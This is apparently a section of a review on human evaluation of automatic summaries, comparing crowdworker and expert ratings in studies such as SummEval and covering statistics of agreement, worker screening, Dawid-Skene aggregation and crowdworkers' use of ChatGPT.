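Fabbri and colleagues used only the experts' ratings to test automatic metrics. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) cites SummEval and Gillick and Liu's paper as reasons for hiring three experienced raters instead of crowdworkers. The raters reconsidered their largest disagreements in a second round, and their average agreement score rose from 0.70 to 0.86.

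### German forum summaries

Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, found much better agreement between crowdworkers and experts. Their source texts were posts from a customer forum run by the German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom. Each summary was supposed to answer a customer's question, such as where to find a customer number. Other crowdworkers had made the summaries by copying three to five sentences from the posts. The posts on a question averaged 555 words in total, and the summaries averaged 63.

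Three workers had already rated each of 256 summaries. To cover a wide range of quality, the researchers sorted the summaries into ten bands by average score and took five from each. In the main experiment, 24 workers rated each of these 50 summaries from 1 to 5 on nine questions: one about overall quality, NIST's five about readability and three about content. The 46 workers who took part had all passed a German test and a test on judging summaries.

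The experts were two master's students in linguistics, who did the same task on the same website. At first they disagreed often. They gave the same score for overall quality to 54% of the summaries, and their kappa was only 0.23, Iskender and colleagues reported in 2021. The two students then met to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores, which raised these figures to 82% and 0.64. The researchers used the averages of the revised scores as the standard for the crowd. These are the rank correlations between the crowd's average ratings and the experts':

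| Question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | 0.83 |
| Referential clarity | 0.74 |
| Overall quality | 0.73 |
| Grammaticality | 0.71 |
| Usefulness of the summary for answering the question | 0.69 |
| Focus | 0.66 |
| Share of the posts' information that the summary keeps | 0.62 |
| Non-redundancy | 0.58 |
| Usefulness of the posts for answering the question | 0.46 |

These correlations are for single summaries, as is SummEval's near-zero result. Iskender and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers could replace experts for judging structure and coherence and, with some caution, for most of the other questions. They recommended experts for judging non-redundancy and the usefulness of the posts. In most cases, crowdworkers agreed more closely with experts when the posts were short and easy to read.

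The wide range of quality probably raised the correlations, especially since the researchers had used other crowdworkers' ratings to find that range. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 50 summaries. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation on overall quality runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.84, still well above zero. None of the nine questions asked whether the summary was accurate, and copied sentences rarely contain invented facts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether these workers would have noticed an error like the one about the manhole cover.

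The 2021 paper also tested 27 summaries that TextRank, a standard extractive method, produced from the same forum posts. The two experts and ten crowdworkers rated each summary. The correlations between crowd and expert ratings were on average 0.12 lower than for the summaries that people had assembled. The difference was statistically significant only for structure and coherence, but 27 summaries are too few to rule out a real drop on the other questions. The crowd also rated the overall quality of the TextRank summaries significantly lower than the experts did, and some workers called them "robotic". The experts also found these summaries difficult, and before discussing their scores they agreed on the overall quality of only 22% of them (kappa −0.04).

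*Towards a Reliable and Robust Methodology for Crowd-Based Subjective Quality Assessment* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2020) compared crowd ratings of the 50 human-made summaries with ratings from 71 people who did the task in a laboratory. The laboratory participants were native German speakers with no special training, and they could ask an instructor questions. The crowd's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.93, depending on the question. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.73 between the crowd and the experts. Working at home instead of in a laboratory therefore made little difference to how people ranked the summaries. The lower correlation with the experts could reflect their training, but an average of 24 people's ratings is also steadier than an average of two experts' ratings.

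### The number of workers needed

With 24 ratings per summary, the researchers could also calculate how many workers were enough. For each question, Iskender and colleagues took the crowd's average after one worker, two workers and so on, and correlated it with the average from the laboratory. They then fitted this curve, where *n* is the number of workers:

correlation = *a*(1 − e<sup>−*bn*</sup>) + *c*

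For overall quality, the fitted values were *a* = 0.543, *b* = 0.313 and *c* = 0.401. The curve predicts a correlation of 0.55 for one worker, 0.73 for three, 0.88 for seven and 0.94 for 24. It bends most sharply at seven workers, after which each additional worker adds little. Across all the questions, this point fell between seven and nine workers. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the experts as the standard, it fell between five and eight.

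Three workers were too few. In the 2021 paper, Iskender and colleagues drew random sets of three ratings per summary from the 24 and correlated their averages with those from the earlier round, which had also used three workers. The correlation ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75, depending on the draw and the question. When they split the 24 ratings into two random halves, the average correlation between the halves was 0.87 for overall quality and 0.63 for the usefulness of the posts, the lowest figure. They recommended about ten workers per summary.

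These numbers show how many workers it takes for the crowd's average to become stable, but a stable average can still differ from the experts'. For the usefulness of the posts, the curve leveled off at eight workers, but the correlation with the experts was only 0.46 even with 24. SummEval used five workers per summary, the bottom of the recommended range, and Gillick and Liu used two, well below it.

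### Content units and translations

Shapira and colleagues' LitePyramid gave crowdworkers a version of the Pyramid method, as Gillick and Liu had suggested. The crowd's system scores correlated well with the experts' Pyramid scores, as did the system rankings, with rank correlations of 0.79 for 2005 and 0.69 for 2006. In a preliminary test, leaving out the 20% of topics on which the workers agreed least raised the rank correlation by six points. These are system-level correlations, so they are more comparable to Gillick and Liu's 0.62 than to SummEval's near-zero result.

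Researchers in machine translation have found similar disagreements. In 2020, WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, used crowdworkers to score translations from Chinese to English, and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark the errors in translations from that competition, and weighted the errors by severity. The professionals ranked human translations first for both language pairs. WMT's crowdworkers had ranked a human translation from Chinese last of nine, and their ranking correlated negatively with the professionals'. But the tasks differed, because those crowdworkers had compared each translation with a reference instead of the Chinese original. In a closer comparison, Freitag and colleagues had crowdworkers and another group of professionals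 use the same scale from 0 to 6. The rank correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.94 for English to German but only 0.34 for Chinese to English, where the crowdworkers ranked first a system that the professionals ranked seventh.

### Which designs produced agreement

The four summarization experiments used these designs:

| Experiment | What the crowd did | Workers per summary | Experts | Correlation with experts |
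|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillick and Liu | Rated news summaries without the articles | 2 | NIST's assessors | 0.62 (8 systems) |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Rated news summaries with the articles | 5 | Three people who had written about summarization | About 0 (1,600 summaries) |
| Iskender and colleagues | Rated extractive summaries of forum posts, after passing two tests | 24 | Two linguistics students | 0.46 to 0.83 (50 summaries) |
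| Shapira and colleagues | Checked news summaries for single facts | 5 | Pyramid annotators | 0.74 to 0.81 (22 to 25 systems) |

Crowdworkers who had passed tests agreed with experts when many of them rated each short forum summary. Crowdworkers also agreed with experts when they checked news summaries for one fact at a time. They did not agree with experts when two or five workers, selected by their approval records, rated the overall quality or the separate dimensions of news summaries.

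## Why crowdworkers and experts give different ratings

Of these experiments, SummEval found the widest gap between crowdworkers and experts. It can also be examined most closely, because every individual score is public. The crowdworkers may have been careless, misunderstood the four dimensions, or let a general impression decide every score (a halo effect). The gap could also come from the experts' second round, when they saw one another's scores, or from real differences over what makes a summary good. Narayanan tested several of these explanations by reanalyzing the scores.

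### One set of ratings, three coefficients

Three papers have measured the gap, and their numbers look very different. Narayanan correlated the two groups' average scores. Haldar and colleagues took the median score of each group and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the medians:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of averages (Narayanan) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
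| Alpha between medians (Haldar and colleagues) | 0.02 | −0.35 | −0.39 | 0.06 |

The negative alpha values do not mean that the crowdworkers preferred the less fluent or less accurate summaries, because alpha also counts a difference in overall severity as disagreement. Correlation ignores that difference. Suppose the experts give four summaries 5, 5, 4 and 4, and the crowdworkers give them 3, 4, 3 and 4. The correlation is 0, but the crowdworkers' scores are one point lower on average. The average squared difference between two scores for the same summary is therefore 1.5, compared with 1.14 for any two scores from the whole pool, so alpha is about −0.31.

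Similarly, in SummEval, the experts' median fluency score was 5 on 86% of the summaries, while the crowd's most common median was 4 on every dimension. On relevance, where the two groups had similar averages, alpha was close to the correlation.

LLM judges, language models prompted to rate summaries, can get negative alpha values for the same reason. When Haldar and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 rate fluency, its alpha with the experts was −0.38, but its rank correlation with them was 0.25. Gemma ranked the summaries in somewhat the same order as the experts but gave them much lower scores. Simple predictors of the experts' scores, which the researchers trained on Gemma's internal activations, reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.58. Part of the improvement came from learning the experts' scale, but the activations evidently also contained information about fluency that was missing from Gemma's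 scores.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports a third figure that is harder to explain, an alpha between experts and crowdworkers as high as 0.247, for relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier say they excluded pairs of judges from the same group. Given the weak correlation between the groups, that should produce an alpha of about 0.04. Pooling all eight judges would produce about 0.24, because 13 of the 28 possible pairs would then come from the same group, where alpha was 0.40 for the experts and 0.48 for the crowd. The published figure may therefore include same-group pairs, although this is an inference from the arithmetic. Haldar and Hockenmaier also used a version of SummEval with 1,700 examples instead of 1,600, which could account for some of the difference.

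### Careless work

SummEval's crowdworkers agreed with one another, which they would not have done if they had clicked at random. Narayanan correlated one worker's scores with the average of the other four and found values from 0.61 to 0.63 on the four dimensions. On relevance, this was slightly higher than the experts' equivalent figure (0.60). The average of five workers had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83. Workers who gave nearly everything a 4 to save time could not have produced these figures either, because the correlations depend on agreement about which summaries deserved higher or lower scores.

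Carelessness is a better explanation in some other studies. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) asked people whether summaries of short stories were faithful. Four workers from Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, labeled each summary. A summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four workers in a group said so. The Mechanical Turk workers found 97% of the summaries faithful and the Upwork workers 64%. When the researchers did the task themselves, they found 45%. Tossing a coin for each answer would have produced only 31%, so the Mechanical Turk workers must have answered "faithful" almost every time, as people would if they skimmed the story and noticed nothing wrong.

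Careless workers can also report errors that do not exist. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 workers from Prolific marked errors in short highlights based on longer descriptions. Only 24% passed two attention checks, despite a bonus for doing so. Experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly more than half.

### What the crowdworkers agreed about

Narayanan next looked at what lay behind the crowdworkers' agreement. One possibility was that they liked certain systems, and another was that they liked certain articles. A statistic called eta squared (η²) measures the share of the variance in scores that a grouping explains:

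η² = Σ *n<sub>g</sub>* (group average − overall average)² / Σ (score − overall average)²

The top sum runs over the groups, each with *n<sub>g</sub>* scores, and the bottom sum runs over all the scores. Suppose that two systems each summarize two articles and receive these scores:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Article 2 | 5 | 3 |

The overall average is 3.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 5. System X averages 4.5 and System Y averages 2.5, each one point from the overall average, so the numerator of η² is 2 × 1² + 2 × 1², or 4. Dividing by 5 gives an η² of 0.8, so the system explains 4/5 of the variance. The two articles average 3 and 4, which gives an η² of 0.2 for the article.

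Even a meaningless grouping explains some variance by chance, and more so when there are many groups. By shuffling the SummEval scores 2,000 times, Narayanan found that chance alone produces an η² of about 0.009 for the 16 systems and 0.062 for the 100 articles. The actual values were these:

| | System, experts | System, crowd | Article, experts | Article, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.300 | 0.006 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
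| Consistency | 0.339 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.155 |
| Fluency | 0.242 | 0.012 | 0.089 | 0.109 |
| Relevance | 0.179 | 0.012 | 0.232 | 0.152 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores and none of the variance in the crowd's. The crowd's scores varied by article more than chance would predict. For example, a worker who enjoyed a story might have rated all its summaries highly. Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers responded to what all sixteen summaries of an article had in common.

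That can only be a small part of the answer. After subtracting the amount expected by chance, the article being summarized accounts for about 5% to 10% of the variance in the crowd's averages. A reliability of 0.83 means about 83% of that variance reflects agreement among the workers. Most of their agreement was therefore about individual summaries. They consistently thought one summary of an article was better than another, but their preferences were unrelated to which system had written it.

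Narayanan also used six versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, to rate the summaries. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the four dimensions, the correlation with the experts was 0.13 for the smallest version and 0.55 for the largest. The correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 and was 0.04 for the largest. A weak judge cannot explain the low correlation with the crowd, because the experts' own scores predicted the crowd's no better. A developer would consider the largest model a useful judge after validating it against the experts, but useless after validating it against the crowd. Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that the crowd's ratings diverged from those of their three LLM judges, one of which reached an alpha of 0.73 with the experts on consistency.

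### Halo effects, misunderstandings and tastes

Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect because the crowd's scores looked so similar across dimensions. The crowdworkers did separate the dimensions less than the experts did, but not by nearly as much as Haldar and colleagues' results suggest. Haldar and colleagues calculated alpha between each pair of dimensions within each group of judges, and the average was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. The experts' alpha was low partly because they scored consistency and fluency much higher than coherence and relevance, and alpha treats that gap as disagreement even if the scores rise and fall together. Narayanan used correlations, which ignore the gap, and got 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the experts.

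A halo effect would not explain the lack of correlation. A worker who gives every dimension the same score still scores good summaries higher than bad ones, as long as their general impression is right. Narayanan therefore averaged each group's scores over all four dimensions, but the two sets of averages correlated at only 0.07.

The same result is evidence against the explanation that workers simply misunderstood the dimensions, because a summary penalized for repetition under consistency instead of fluency would still have lost points overall. Fabbri and colleagues thought that workers had made this mistake with the summary that contained "camera camera camera". But that summary scored 0.6 points lower than the clear summary of the same article on each of consistency, fluency and relevance, so the scores do not show that anybody mistook the repetition for a factual error.

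Length does not explain the crowdworkers' scores either, since its correlation with them was between −0.01 and 0.09. Summary length also varied greatly between systems, so a preference for long or short summaries would have favored some systems over others. The same is true of most other preferences. Some of the 16 systems copied whole sentences from the article while others paraphrased, and some wrote much more coherently than others. If the workers had preferred, for example, detail, simple wording or a familiar journalistic style, some systems should have scored higher. A real difference in values between crowdworkers and experts is therefore hard to reconcile with the complete absence of a system effect.

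The experts' second round may have made their scores more similar, but it is unlikely to have removed a correlation with the crowdworkers' scores. The experts rechecked only their largest disagreements, and the LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with theirs even though it saw nobody's scores. Still, the two groups followed different procedures, so the result "licenses no inference about annotator skill", as Narayanan writes. The crowdworkers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, and their average scores were reliable. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval had the information needed to repeat this test on single items, so it is unclear whether the pattern would appear in other datasets.

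### Could the scores be attached to the wrong summaries?

A clerical error could produce the same pattern. In the example with two systems and two articles, suppose somebody swaps the two scores for article 2, so that System X gets 3 and System Y gets 5. Both systems now average 3.5, and the share of variance explained by the system falls from 0.8 to 0, while the share explained by the article stays at 0.2. If all five workers' scores for each summary were swapped together, the workers would agree with one another just as much as before. But their scores would no longer be related to the length of the summary, the experts' scores or an LLM judge's scores, except through differences between articles.

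This matches the published results for SummEval, but it is inferred from the numbers, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. Narayanan checked that the scores reproduced published values of alpha, but that check could not detect a swap within articles, which would leave alpha unchanged. *HaRiM+* (2022) plotted the crowd's scores against the experts', found no relationship, and relied on the experts because their agreement had improved after the second round. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used the crowd's scores to represent a dataset's original labels and the experts' scores as the correct answers, but did not claim that the crowd's labels were errors.

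The details of SummEval limit what kind of error could have occurred. Each worker saw the summaries in a different random order, so recording scores by screen position would have destroyed the workers' agreement with one another. The scores would have to have moved after all five workers' ratings of each summary were collected. Swapping the names of two systems would not be enough, because each system's scores would have stayed together and the system effect would have survived. The order of the scores would have to have changed from article to article. The error would also have to predate publication, since Fabbri and colleagues themselves found a correlation near zero.

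An error is more plausible because other crowds, such as Gillick and Liu's workers and the raters of German forum summaries, agreed with experts much more closely. Fabbri and colleagues printed three summaries of the Buckingham Palace article, and the crowd gave its lowest fluency score to the one with the repeated word. This is weak evidence against an error, since it would happen by chance about one time in three.

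The original Mechanical Turk records could settle whether SummEval's released crowd ratings are wrong. If the records no longer exist, new workers could rate a few dozen of the summaries. If their scores agreed with the experts' but not with the old crowd's, the released crowd ratings would probably be wrong. Until somebody does one of these checks, the near-zero correlation between SummEval's crowd and expert ratings is weak evidence about crowdworkers in general.

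### How good a standard experts are

All these comparisons use the experts' scores as the standard, but SummEval's experts did not agree closely on every dimension, even after their second round. Haldar and colleagues compared each expert with the median of the other two and found an average alpha of 0.75 for consistency, 0.60 for coherence, 0.57 for fluency and 0.42 for relevance.

Discussion can raise agreement between raters without making their scores more accurate. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization*, three raters scored product summaries, then discussed their scores until no two differed by more than one point. This raised their agreement, measured by alpha, from 0.70 to 0.86. Alpha would probably have risen under that rule even if they had settled every dispute at random. For faithfulness, it rose from 0.79 to 0.91, and one rater may well have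 pointed out a factual error the others had missed. It rose more for specificity, from 0.61 to 0.84. How specific a summary should be is harder to verify than a fact, so more of that increase may be due to persuasion or compromise.

Experts also miss errors. Subbiah and colleagues tested three ways of finding mistakes in 96 summaries written by OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2022 to 2024. In the first, three Upwork workers labeled every sentence and explained any error they found. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85, which most researchers would accept as proof of good labels. In the second, three of the researchers served as the experts and labeled whole summaries. They initially agreed on only 46% of the labels and discussed the rest until they were unanimous. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three new Upwork workers decided whether each one was real.

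The sentence-by-sentence method found 35 unfaithful summaries. In 14 of them, all three workers had noticed the same error, and the experts rejected 13 of these. In the other 21, only two workers had noticed the same error, and the experts rejected 11. The experts missed an error in a summary of a horror story, which said that a man prepares a meal for a woman before killing her. The story mentions only one plate, because the meal is for him alone. The experts also found errors that both groups of workers had missed. One summary described a terrier named Tomorrow, but the dog had only misunderstood a woman who said "I'll see you tomorrow".

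With GPT-4's suggestions, workers rejected 16 of the 21 difficult summaries, but the suggestions sometimes misled them. In one case, GPT-4 listed three supposed errors, none of them real, and the workers accepted one. Subbiah and colleagues reviewed the results by hand and combined the labels from all three methods. Any single method, including the experts', would have made the summaries look more accurate than they were.

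Subject knowledge matters more when an ordinary reader can't see the errors. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, recruited doctors who averaged almost 22 years' experience. Each doctor wrote a 200- to 300-word answer to one clinical question, based on published research. Three language models (Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1) answered the same questions in early 2025. Each doctor then judged the four answers to each of five other questions without knowing who had written them.

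The doctors scored correctness, completeness and conciseness by deducting a point from 10 for each flaw, and also rated how useful each answer was. They gave their colleagues' answers and Sonnet's similar scores. The averages were 9.14 and 9.12 for correctness and 9.52 each for conciseness. The differences in completeness (8.86 and 8.40) and usefulness (8.14 and 7.34) were not statistically significant. Yet the doctors chose the human answer as their favorite in 26 of 50 cases, about twice as often as if they had picked at random from the four answers.

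The judges' comments give some of the reasons. They valued references to the most important trials, writers who interpreted the evidence instead of listing it, and practical details such as doses. They objected to doses that researchers had tested but doctors do not use. A layperson would be very unlikely to notice this problem, and the scoring rules had no separate category for it. But the judges had written the human answers themselves, so they may have favored their own profession's way of writing. They correctly identified the human answer 64% of the time, and recognizing a colleague's work could have influenced their preferences.

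Even doctors may not share a single standard. Lozano and colleagues limited the study to one specialty partly because clinicians had disagreed widely in their earlier evaluations. The headache specialists' judgments are a sensible standard for summaries that doctors will use, but their expertise would be much less relevant to a news summary, whose readers mostly have no special training.

### Whose preferences count

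Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021) argue in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race* that people from different social groups want different things from summaries, and that researchers should measure these differences. They reject the idea that disagreement makes laypeople unsuitable as judges. If the judges are mostly students or come from an unrepresentative crowd, developers may build systems that suit some readers better than others. The three product-summary raters, for example, were all male students between 24 and 32, although people of any age or gender may read product summaries.

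Jørgensen and Søgaard asked workers on Mechanical Turk to compare two extractive summaries of Wikipedia biographies. One came from TextRank, a 2004 method, and the other from MatchSum, a 2020 system with much better ROUGE scores. Most groups preferred MatchSum, including women over 30 (57% to 38%) and men under 30 (53% to 40%). But women under 30 slightly preferred TextRank (48% to 45%), as did Black participants under 30 (49% to 43%). TextRank included the biography's opening sentence, which usually explains who the person is, about twice as often as MatchSum did, and this helped to predict these two groups' choices.

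The evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Jørgensen and Søgaard report that young women "significantly preferred" TextRank, but the gap was under three percentage points. Even if all of the study's roughly 2,000 comparisons had come from young women, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The reported significance may instead refer to the larger difference between young women and other participants. The paper also gives identical percentages for white participants under and over 30, which looks like a copying error. Jørgensen and Søgaard call the small size of some groups a major limitation and recommend larger studies.

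The social background of the people who write references may matter too. When workers picked the three most important sentences of each biography, MatchSum's ROUGE-1 score was 0.44 against the choices of white men, 0.35 against those of other men, 0.42 against those of white women, and 0.37 against those of other women. An automatic metric can therefore be biased toward one group's idea of importance even if no human judge rates the summaries.

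Social differences are a poor explanation for SummEval, where the crowdworkers agreed with one another and favored no system. They also don't justify the ratings of the Mechanical Turk workers who called 97% of the story summaries faithful. Subbiah and colleagues observed that many such errors are obvious once pointed out, so researchers may be able to tell oversights from differences in taste by showing judges the relevant passage and asking again. A judge who overlooked the single plate will probably change the label, but a reader who prefers summaries that start by explaining who someone is has no reason to change that preference.

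## Screening and training crowdworkers

Some of the disagreement between crowdworkers and experts comes from workers who skim, guess or misread the question. Researchers have many ways to keep such answers out of their data, and each works against a particular failure:

| Control | Failure it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum approval rate and number of past tasks | Workers whose earlier clients rejected their work | Poor work that earlier clients never checked |
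| Location filter | Workers unlikely to know the language well | Fluent workers who skim, and people who hide where they are |
| Qualification test | Workers who can't do the task or misunderstand it | People who try hard only on the test |
| Hidden questions with known answers | Misunderstanding, or effort that fades partway through | Mistakes of a kind the questions don't cover |
| Attention check | Workers who don't read the page | Workers who read it and judge badly |
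| Repeated items | Random answers | Consistent mistakes |
| Minimum time | Answers that come before anyone could have read the text | Workers who leave the page open |
| Higher pay | Hurrying to earn a reasonable wage | People who hurry anyway |
| Feedback | Misunderstandings that a worker would otherwise repeat | Carelessness |

Approval filters cost nothing, but they are weak because clients approve almost everything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied the records of 408 people on Prolific and found that researchers had approved 99.7% of the work these people did without help from AI. SummEval's crowdworkers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%, which a worker could have met even with about 300 rejections. Their released ratings hardly correlate with the experts'. The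 human evaluation in *SCURank* required only 500 completed tasks and a 90% approval rate, along with English as a primary language.

Attention checks and known-answer questions are easy to confuse. For the Harwick bridge item, an attention check might be an instruction to choose 2 regardless of the summary. A known-answer question could use Summary A, which has "weeks" where the source has "months". A worker who reads every word but doesn't compare the summary with the source would pass the attention check and fail the known-answer question. Known-answer questions suit accuracy better than overall quality, because the researcher's "correct" answer about quality may be only a preference.

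Repeating items to check for consistency can also miss careless workers. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale will match their earlier score only about one time in five, but someone who gives everything a 4 will match it every time.

Paying crowdworkers more doesn't solve the problem by itself, as Gillick and Liu found when they tried it. Feedback can improve a worker's judgment, but researchers have to keep the same workers long enough to correct them, as OpenAI did with its labelers in 2020.

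### Twelve workers out of 200

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) combined several of these controls in a two-stage process on Mechanical Turk. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Two hundred of them, in four rounds of 50, took a qualification task that began with training. The training used good and bad examples to explain six qualities: whether a summary is understandable, free of repetition, grammatical, coherent, faithful to the article, and focused on the article's most important information. Workers restated the instructions in their own words, then read three articles, each with one summary, and answered yes or no on whether the summary had each quality. The last article included an attention check. The researchers compared the workers' answers with their own.

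Of the 200 workers, 62 failed the attention check despite their excellent approval rates. Of the rest, 8 answered everything correctly and 18 made one mistake, and these 26 qualified for the second stage. Excluding the workers who failed the attention check raised average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) across the four rounds from 0.25 to 0.41.

The second stage tested endurance by asking workers to complete ten tasks, each with an article and four summaries. They scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it captured the important information. The ten tasks took about an hour. Seven of the 26 workers never started and another seven gave up, which left 12, or 6% of those who had entered. The whole process cost $514, about $43 per successful worker. The qualification task paid $1, or about $2 an hour by the researchers' own figures, and the endurance task paid $7.50 an hour.

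This stage only required workers to finish the tasks, so it did not remove every careless worker. One of the 12 submitted most of the tasks faster than a person reading 130 words a minute could have read the articles. Removing that worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. Three researchers from outside the project did the same ten tasks, and their alpha was only 0.20.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 workers a different job, which 8 of them finished. In each of 30 tasks, they compared a reference with four other summaries. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much of each summary's information appeared in the reference and how much of the reference's information appeared in the summary. A group from CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit reliable workers, did the same tasks, as did a group of Mechanical Turk workers who had met the location and approval requirements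 but had taken no test.

| Workers | Number | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both stages | 8 | 0.53 |
| CloudResearch | 8 | 0.51 |
| Location and approval filters only | 276 | 0.08 |

Agreement (alpha) was barely above chance among the 276 workers screened with filters alone. Practice may explain some of the difference between them and the other workers, who completed all 30 tasks, because the 276 completed only about two each. Removing the fastest of the 276 and those who had done fewer than three tasks left 25 people but hardly changed alpha.

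### Agreement without accuracy

The researchers also checked 50 of the scores against the median judgment of a group of experts. The rank correlation was 0.03 for the workers who had passed both stages, 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers, and 0.83 for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that the crowdworkers' confidence intervals were too wide to support a conclusion. For those who had passed both stages, the interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65.

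These figures are hard to reconcile with the individual scores in the paper's appendix, which give a rank correlation of about 0.3 for the workers who passed both stages. The published interval is also about as wide as ten scores would produce, not 50. The near-zero result may therefore be too low, but even 0.3 would be low for workers who agreed with one another so well.

Some of the crowdworkers' mistakes were obvious. One reference concerned a chief executive who rarely speaks in public, and the summary read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." When asked how much of the summary's information was in the reference, the experts gave it a 1. The workers who had passed both stages gave it a median score of 5, as did those from CloudResearch. In another case, the reference and the summary both said that two endangered red panda cubs had been born at a wildlife park, and differed only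 in whether they said "on" or "in" the Isle of Man. The experts gave this pair a 5, and the workers who had passed gave it a 2.

Screening crowdworkers by how much they agree with each other can't remove mistakes that they share. If 20 workers judge accuracy by how well informed a summary sounds and 10 others check the summary against its source, a researcher who keeps the workers who agree most with the group will keep the 20 and drop the 10.

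The qualification task compared workers' answers with the researchers', so it selected for more than agreement. But workers judged a summary against an article with a yes or no, while in the later task they judged how much information two summaries shared, so passing the qualification didn't prove that they understood the later task. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the endurance stage. This check would work best if it used the same question as the real task.

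### Weighting workers by their estimated accuracy

A researcher can give more weight to answers from workers who seem accurate instead of removing the other workers. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene, who developed it to combine doctors' diagnoses, according to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019). They published it in 1979, long before online crowdwork.

The method describes each worker with a confusion matrix, which *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) defines as the probability that the worker gives each answer when a particular answer is true. If the question is whether a summary contains an error, two numbers are enough: how often the worker reports an error when there is one, and how often when there is none. The difficulty is that the researcher needs the true answers to calculate these rates, and needs the rates to work out the true answers. Dawid and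 Skene's solution is to alternate between the two:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate each worker's confusion matrix and how common each answer is.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each possible answer for every summary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing. Then choose the most probable answer for each summary.

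*SkillAggregation* (2024) describes the same loop but starts from guessed confusion matrices instead of guessed answers. In step 3, the probability that *c* is the true answer is proportional to

*π<sub>c</sub>* × *h*<sub>1</sub>(*c*) × *h*<sub>2</sub>(*c*) × … × *h<sub>M</sub>*(*c*)

Here *π<sub>c</sub>* is how common answer *c* is, *M* is the number of workers, and *h<sub>m</sub>*(*c*) is the probability that worker *m* would have answered as they did if *c* were true.

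For example, five workers check 20 summaries for errors, and the majority finds errors in 10 of them. Workers 1 and 2 each agree with the majority on 9 of the 10 summaries with errors and 9 of the 10 without. Workers 3, 4 and 5 each agree with it on 6 of the 10 in each group. In one summary, only workers 1 and 2 report an error, so it passes as accurate by three votes to two.

If that summary does contain an error, the probability of these five votes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0518. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.0022. Both answers were equally common, so the probability of an error is 0.0518 / (0.0518 + 0.0022), or 0.96. After a single round, the votes of the two better workers outweigh those of the other three. Their estimated accuracy will rise further in the next round, because this summary now counts mostly in their favor.

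Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the workers' errors are independent given the true answer, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly. Suppose workers 3, 4 and 5 never open the source and all judge by tone. They would form the majority on every summary, so the first round would estimate their accuracy at 100%. The method would then give almost no weight to the two workers who did read the source. A few questions with known answers would reveal the problem, because they measure accuracy without relying on other workers' answers.

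Zhang and colleagues tried a related model, MACE, on their 276 untested workers. It estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of answers, and they dropped everyone below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, they kept 19% of the workers and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.38. At 0.7, alpha reached 0.75, but 12 of the 30 tasks had no workers left. Some of this increase is expected because MACE estimates competence partly from agreement. The paper reports the remaining workers' correlation with the experts at only one threshold, where it was 0.10. Taking the median of every five workers kept all the data but only raised alpha to 0.19, less than the 0.30 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for averages.

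### Workers who use language models

Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, workers have also been able to use a language model to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study, and it was right about 99% of the time in tests. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries a probability above 50% of being ChatGPT's work, and 15 a probability of at least 98%, so the researchers estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. Keystroke records supported the classifier's results. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written.

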